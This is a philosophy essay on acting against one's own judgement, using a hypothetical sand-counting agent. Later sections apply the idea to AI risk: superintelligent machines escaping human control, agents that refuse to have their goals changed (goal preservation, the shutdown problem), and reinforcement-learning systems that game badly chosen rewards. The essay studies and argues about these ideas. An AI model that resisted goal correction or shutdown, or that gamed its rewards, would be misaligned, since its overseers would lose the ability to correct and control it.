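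A reluctant counter could be like Huck. Suppose the islanders taught it that disturbing sand is a sin, but they learn from its weekly tally when the beach is washing away. The counter sees that these warnings save their houses and keeps counting for that reason, without ever weighing it against what they taught it. It would be responding to a good reason that it leaves out when it judges its goal. The original counter is almost the opposite. It considers the eggs, the pointlessness and its own enjoyment when it judges its goal, but responds only to the number of grains when it acts.

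Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's objections are more fundamental, because she denies that any enkratic requirement holds without exception. She works mainly on the version for belief, which prohibits believing something while believing that one's evidence doesn't support it, but her argument can be adapted to action. Suppose the counter's tide tables make it 90 per cent likely that the sea will flood a turtle nest by noon, so it ought to move the eggs. An eminent statistician then tells it, mistakenly, that tables like these support a figure of only 10 per cent. The counter has good reason to trust her, so it may rationally believe that it ought to leave the eggs where they are. But she has told it nothing new about the sea, and the tables may still support moving them. If rationality means responding correctly to one's evidence, the counter should then move the eggs while believing that it ought not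 to.

Many philosophers would reply that the statistician's testimony weakens the support the tables give, so the counter should no longer be confident of a flood. Its belief and action can then match after all. Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that it is very hard to find a general theory on which such evidence always has that effect.

She still has to explain why acting against one's judgement looks irrational. She argues that it usually shows a bad disposition. Suppose an agent is right about what it ought to do in 95 cases out of 100. If it is disposed to ignore its judgements, it will go wrong in those 95 cases, and we can criticise the disposition even in the five cases where it turns out well. Huck's disposition is better than this, because he ignores his conscience for Jim's sake and wouldn't do so for just anything.

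Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is little help in defending the reluctant counter. Even if the enkratic requirement has exceptions, its case isn't one of them, because the counter has no misleading evidence about its reasons and would carry on counting whether its judgement was right or wrong.

### Whether a goal gives its owner a reason

Perhaps the counter could still claim to be rational in one respect, because it takes the means to its end. Christine Korsgaard argued in "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997) that the requirement to take the means to one's ends can't stand alone. One of her examples is Howard, who needs a course of injections to live past fifty but refuses them because he is terrified of needles. He seems irrational. But if his ends are simply whatever he wants most when he acts, he wants to avoid needles more than he wants to live, and refusing the injections is a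 good means to his end.

Korsgaard argues, roughly, that a requirement can guide an agent only if the agent could violate it. If an agent's end is whatever it actually pursues, it can never fail to take the means to its end, because any failure would show that it had some other end. There must therefore be a difference between the end an agent has and the end it is pursuing. Korsgaard thought that only a principle about which ends are worth pursuing could supply this difference. On her view, to will an end is to commit oneself to it as something one has reason to do, so someone who denies that there are any reasons for having ends can't keep the requirement to take the means.

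If she is right, wanting more grains gives the reluctant counter no reason to fetch the sieve, because it thinks it ought to stop and so has made no such commitment to its tally. The desire only makes it likely to fetch the sieve.

A Humean can reply that an agent may fail to pursue its end even if nothing makes the end worthwhile. Howard may have spent twenty years eating vegetables, running before breakfast and saving for his old age. That pattern shows a strong and lasting desire for a long life. When he refuses the injection, he departs from the pattern, just as the smoker who most wants health departs from his when he smokes. We can say Howard has failed by the standard of his own desires without saying that a long life is good.

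James Dreier offered another defence in the same year. He argued that the instrumental requirement can't come from a further desire, since an agent would need the same requirement to act on that desire. The requirement can therefore have a special status, and a Humean can accept it without accepting any requirements about which ends to have.

These replies explain how an agent can fail by its own standard, which was Korsgaard's first worry, but they don't show that meeting that standard gives it a reason to act. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by adopting the goal of killing him. A murderer who carelessly buys sugar instead of arsenic is still muddled, and it seems best to treat this as a failure of coherence, like failing to satisfy Broome's requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,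 there is considerable agreement that an agent violates *some* requirement if it intends an end, believes it will achieve that end only if it now intends a certain means, and doesn't intend the means. Philosophers disagree about what the requirement is and whether anyone has a reason to obey it.

Understood in this way, the counter can satisfy the requirement equally well by fetching the sieve or by giving up its aim of a high tally. An efficient counter has therefore avoided one kind of muddle, but its efficiency is no evidence that it ought to be counting.

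Whether the counter ought to be counting depends on where reasons come from. On a desire-based theory, an agent ought to do whatever would best satisfy its strongest desires taken together. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, argues that a naturalistic approach to philosophy favours such theories. If the counter's desire for grains outweighs everything else it wants, these theories imply that it ought to count, so its belief that it ought to stop is false. On a value-based theory, what an agent ought to pursue depends on what is worth pursuing. If crushing turtle eggs for a tally isn't worth pursuing, the counter's belief is true and the fault lies in its goal.

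The two kinds of theory differ on what the counter should change, but both imply that it should change something. If full rationality includes both knowing one's reasons and acting on them, a fully rational agent can't think that it ought overall to stop counting and still go on. Only someone who agrees with Hume that desires and choices are never contrary to reason can avoid this conclusion. If moral reasons can be outweighed, a counter that thinks its counting is immoral but best overall may still be fully rational.

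### Two notions of intelligence

The same standards have caused trouble in the debate about whether advanced artificial intelligence could threaten humanity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They take its first premise, that machines may become superintelligent and escape human control, to be about *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. They take its second premise, the orthogonality thesis, to be about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reach given goals. Each premise may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the two together because they are about different kinds of intelligence.

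Müller and Cannon think that a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them. Even a person brought up to count grains of sand could do this. They list four ways to reject this claim. A superintelligent machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but not inclined to. It might reflect but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think all four conflict with what we know of human beings, who sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

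Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it wouldn't be superintelligent. He also rules out a machine that revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. This doesn't rule out the reluctant counter, which has changed only its opinion of its goal.

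Häggström's main claim is that a machine would rarely revise its final goal after reflecting on it. A machine that maximises paperclips might consider whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To choose between the two goals, it needs a criterion. Because it hasn't yet changed its goal, it will choose whichever one leads to more paperclips, which will usually be the goal it already has.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that if the machine did see this and changed its goal, its final goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. This looks like the move that Piper criticised in utility theory, since one could describe any change of mind that way afterwards. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat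 circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. He also accepts that his argument fails if moral truths exist and every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey them. He calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

It is also unclear whether Häggström's machine could be reluctant. For a machine that wants only to win at Go, he says, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false. If "wrong" means "bad for my goal", the reluctant counter is confused, because counting serves its goal. But Häggström also considers claims that don't depend on the machine's goal, such as the claim that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. He expects the machine to agree and carry on, because it cares about Go. This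 machine is closer to the reluctant counter, though it could know that an act violates a commandment without judging the act wrong.

A commenter on the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* offers a Humean explanation for Müller and Cannon's observation about human beings, which is that people who reason about ethics are weighing some of their desires against others. On this account, someone brought up to count sand could turn against it because he also likes turtles, or wants his neighbours to respect him. A machine that wanted only a high tally would have no desires to set against counting. It could reflect indefinitely, but its reflections wouldn't give it a motive to stop counting.

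Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon distinguishes being good at moral questions from caring about the answers, and it doesn't depend on a theory of ethical reasoning. A superintelligent machine might be the best moral philosopher ever and still have no motive to act on its moral conclusions. People revise their goals, but Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This isn't entirely convincing, because people sometimes starve themselves for a cause.

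He also discusses whether judgement internalism would make a superintelligent machine moral. If a machine says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist will say that its moral judgement, like the amoralist's, wasn't sincere. This changes how we describe the machine but doesn't make it less dangerous. On Smith's weaker view, the machine may have made a genuine judgement and be practically irrational. Bostrom's notion of intelligence allows a highly intelligent agent to be irrational in that sense.

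Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system to maximise a reward they specify. They can make a system very good at maximising almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. For example, some systems trained on video games have learned to move in endless circles to collect points. He leaves open whether engineers could use any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only certain rewards produced such broad abilities, high intelligence would limit an agent's possible goals.

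Müller and Cannon are right that an agent could be excellent at reaching its goals and still lack something we expect of a fully rational person. But to be dangerous, a machine needs only the abilities that would let it escape control, and Müller and Cannon haven't shown that those abilities come with a motive to give up a goal it judges wrong.

### Dropping a goal one condemns

Suppose someone offers the reluctant counter the pill that removes the desire to count. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the usual argument that a utility maximiser would refuse the pill so that it could keep maximising its current utility function. Using decision theory, Gallow found in *Instrumental Convergence?* that even if an agent's desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality gives it some bias towards preserving them.

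Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time, because there is no cake on Monday and eating cake is no longer her goal on Tuesday.

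Southan and his co-authors distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. People who think that almost any intelligent agent would guard its goals can appeal only to means-rationality, because an agent that chose its ends for good reasons might well give up a goal such as counting sand. Southan and his co-authors don't predict that agents will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They claim only that abandoning a goal isn't instrumentally irrational.

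A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose her goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. According to the critic, she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it. The paper already contained a reply to this kind of objection, which is that an agent may rationally set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes.

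That answer seems wrong about Marian but right about someone who gives up a goal on the spot. If the instrumental requirement prohibits a combination of attitudes, Marian has the prohibited combination on the first day. She intends the wall to be blue, believes that this depends on her pressing the button now, and doesn't intend to press it. If she had decided that she no longer cared about the wall, she would not have intended it to be blue, and would not have violated the requirement. The requirement therefore allows an agent to give up a goal, but not to keep it without intending the steps the agent believes are necessary. The counter could likewise give up its tally and take the pill without violating the requirement.

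An agent also needs some motive to take the pill, and whether it has one depends on how it evaluates the future. Another critic of the paper distinguished agents that maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t)$$

from agents that maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is the agent's present standard for judging it, and $V_t$ is the standard the agent will have at time $t$. Suppose a day scores 1 if it meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't. The counter expects to reach its target on six of the next ten days. The pill would stop it counting and leave it wanting only to lie in the sun, which it could do every day.

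| How the counter evaluates the future | Refuse the pill | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has now | 6 | 0 |
| By the goal it will have each day | 6 | 10 |

The first agent refuses the pill. The second takes it eagerly, and would do so even if it thought counting was noble, because lying in the sun is easier. Neither chooses because it judges counting to be wrong. Southan replies that the paper's argument isn't about which choice satisfies an agent most, because once an agent abandons a goal, that goal can no longer go unsatisfied. That may be so, but it doesn't explain what would lead such an agent to choose either way.

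Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes change that goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine telling the paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the machine will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

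More often, an agent has a motive to drop a goal because it has other goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if staying in existence helps an agent achieve one of its goals, it may not serve the agent's goals taken together. Likewise, keeping a goal may help an agent achieve that goal without serving its goals as a whole. Suppose the reluctant counter gives a month's counting a value of 10 and the wrong it does by counting a value of −4. Keeping the goal is then worth 6, so it will refuse a pill that is worth 0. If the wrong counted for −12, it would welcome the pill, but it should already have stopped counting, since counting would be worth −2.

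However, the numbers may change during the day. The counter might weigh the wrong at −12 at night, when it has just washed the broken shells out of its sieve, and at −4 again by morning. On most evenings it resolves to stop, but it usually goes back to work the next morning. Taking the pill at night would then be the most efficient way to do what it wants at that moment. People do much the same when they throw out their cigarettes before going to bed.

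A counter whose desire for grains always outweighs its scruples has no such opportunity. If it believes that it ought overall to take the pill and knows that it could, it violates the enkratic requirement by refusing, however many extra grains it counts as a result. But convincing it that it violates this requirement would only give it another true belief about what it ought to do, and it already has one that it doesn't act on.
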